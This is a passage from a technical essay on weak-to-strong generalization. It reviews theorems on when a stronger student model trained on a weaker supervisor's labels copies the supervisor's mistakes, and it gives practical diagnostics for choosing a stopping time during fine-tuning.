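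$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{s}{c},$$

which is 75% when the two are equal and 97% when the signal is ten times stronger.

The theorem requires the number of weak labels to lie within a range. With too few, the student also guesses at random. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once weak labels far outnumber features, and sooner if the student's features moderately emphasize the supervisor's mistakes.

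This theorem lets a nearly useless supervisor produce a nearly perfect student without breaking the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because that limit concerns squared error and the theorem concerns accuracy. A student that always predicts one hundredth of the right value has a squared error of 0.98, hardly better than predicting zero, but it classifies perfectly because it always gets the sign right.

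A student can benefit from a shortage of weak labels even when its features are no better than its supervisor's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) includes a model in which the student and supervisor have the same features and training rule, and both train to convergence. The student does better than its supervisor when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With fewer labels than features, the student can reproduce only part of what the supervisor learned, and that part may contain more truth than error.

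In the two-direction example, this can either lower or raise the student's error. Suppose the student sees a single weak label, for an input of typical size in both directions. The smallest weights that fit the label give the student an error of 0.15 if the supervisor's two components add up on that input, and 0.53 if they partly cancel. A second label, for a different input, determines both components, so the student copies the supervisor and has an error of 0.37. With thousands of directions, these chance effects average out, and the outcome depends on how the truth and the mistakes are spread over strong and weak directions.

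When the student has more features than its supervisor, Zeinalpour and Najafi find that whichever is scarcer, weak labels or the student's features, determines how much of the supervisor's error passes to the student. More labels help when features are scarcer, but adding too many when labels are scarcer ends the gain. They also cite large experiments with language models in which too many labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage, even though the student was much larger. So a developer who keeps generating weak labels may need early stopping where a smaller dataset would not have required it.

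### A student that cannot represent the mistakes

Early stopping is also unnecessary if the student is unable to copy the mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure this inability by the misfit, which is the trained student's squared error against the weak labels. They prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

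The theorem has three main conditions. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning any average of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer. The true function must be in the set, and the student must be the function in the set that fits the weak labels best.

Suppose the student in the two-direction example can use only the first direction. The closest it can get to $(0.9, 0.6)$ is $(0.9, 0)$, so the misfit is 0.36 and the student's error is $0.37 - 0.36 = 0.01$. The student reaches this error at the end of training, and it is lower than the more flexible student's error at any stopping time. If the student can use both directions, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than its supervisor.

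A second theorem allows for a finite number of weak labels and a truth slightly outside the set, but adds some error terms. In experiments on predicting molecular properties, where the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a pretrained model, the gain was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification with cross-entropy, and partly to non-convex sets.

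A developer can measure misfit without correct labels, but misfit alone does not show when to stop. The theorem covers only the student's best fit, and a student partway through training has a misfit simply because it has not finished. At $t = 3$ in the example, the misfit is 0.20 whether the truth is $(1, 0)$ or $(0.9, 1.2)$, but stopping there lowers the error from 0.37 to 0.045 in the first case and raises it from 0.36 to 1.09 in the second.

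Misfit can measure harm even at the end of training. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with better features supervised the other, the misfit was about equal to the accuracy lost. The same happened when they gave both models little data for learning features, because the smaller model then learned better ones. They suggest choosing among several trained students by subtracting each one's misfit from the supervisor's error and taking the smallest result. This worked well on the molecules, but measuring the supervisor's error requires correct labels.

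### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian argument suggests that any sufficiently strong student will eventually imitate its supervisor. Such a student can represent at least two explanations of its training labels. The labels could be the right answers with some errors mixed in, or whatever the supervisor would output. If the supervisor is a fixed model, only the second explanation predicts every label perfectly.

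Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student's rival explanation is "the right answer, with a 30% chance of error". For each label, the logarithm of the odds moves towards imitation by an average of

$$0.7\ln\frac{1}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.61,$$

which multiplies the odds by about 1.84. A student that starts out a million to one against imitation would change its mind after about 23 labels. Giving every weak label half its weight would only double that number. To prevent imitation for good, the developer would have to limit the total influence of the weak labels, and a limit on training time or on the number of labels is a way to do that.

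This agrees with the theorems. In the random-feature models, the student copies its supervisor in the limit of long training, and in the models with limited data, it does so when there are too many weak labels. Only the misfit account avoids the objection, because it assumes a student that cannot express the second explanation however much data it is trained on.

The argument is much less useful for predicting when imitation begins. Starting odds of a million to one against imitation are far too low if the student has to work out everything about its supervisor. If describing the supervisor's behaviour takes 100,000 bits, the starting odds of imitation are more like $2^{-100{,}000}$, and the student needs about 113,000 labels before it begins to imitate. Simple regularities in the mistakes take far fewer bits to describe. A student could therefore learn almost at once that its supervisor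 is wrong about long examples, as happened in Burns and colleagues' experiment, and never learn the supervisor's more intricate mistakes. Fine-tuning by gradient descent is also not exact Bayesian reasoning, and larger students in the same experiments repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, although the objection might lead us to expect more.

Some theory also supports the idea that a larger student can help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a regression model in which a large enough student approaches an average over possible supervisors instead of the one that labelled its data. Averaging removes errors specific to one supervisor, but errors that all of them share would remain.

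### Telling the cases apart in a fine-tuning run

The theorems reach different conclusions about stopping because they limit the student in different ways.

| Result | Can the student copy its supervisor? | Weak labels | Is early stopping needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues | Yes | Unlimited | Yes |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear*, abundant data | Yes | Many | Yes, in simulations |
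| *From Linear to Nonlinear*, scarce data | Yes | Few | No |
| Wu and Sahai | Yes | Fewer than the features | No |
| Charikar and colleagues | No | Unlimited, or a large sample | No |

A developer can find out which case is closest by training one student for much longer than planned and measuring how often it agrees with its supervisor, both on the training examples and on new ones.

| Agreement on training examples | Agreement on new examples | What probably limits copying |
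|---|---|---|
| Near 100% | Near 100% | Nothing, so only an earlier checkpoint can be better |
| Near 100% | Clearly lower | The number of weak labels |
| Clearly below 100% and no longer rising | About the same | The student's capacity |
| Still rising | Still rising | Training time |

Repeating the run with half as many weak labels would help to confirm the diagnosis. The student's agreement with the weak labels on new examples should be lower in the smaller run if a shortage of labels limits copying, but should hardly change if capacity is the limit. In principle, a developer could also use unlabelled inputs to estimate how fast the student would learn different patterns, and check whether the speeds differ enough for a good stopping time to exist. For a language model, this estimate would be reliable only if fine-tuning changes the weights very little.

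These measurements don't require correct labels, but they can't show whether the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, because a student that has misunderstood the task also disagrees. Finding a stopping time therefore requires some correct labels, or an assumption about the truth that only correct labels could check.

The number can be small if the developer spends them only on examples where two checkpoints disagree. With two possible answers, if the checkpoints disagree on a share $D$ of examples and the later one is right on a share $r$ of those, its accuracy is higher by

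$$D\,(2r-1).$$

We can measure $D$ on any unlabelled examples. Suppose the checkpoints disagree on 5% of examples, and the later one is right on 60 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. The later checkpoint is then about one percentage point more accurate, with a standard error of half a point. Measuring the difference as precisely with examples chosen at random from the full set would take about 2,000 correct labels.
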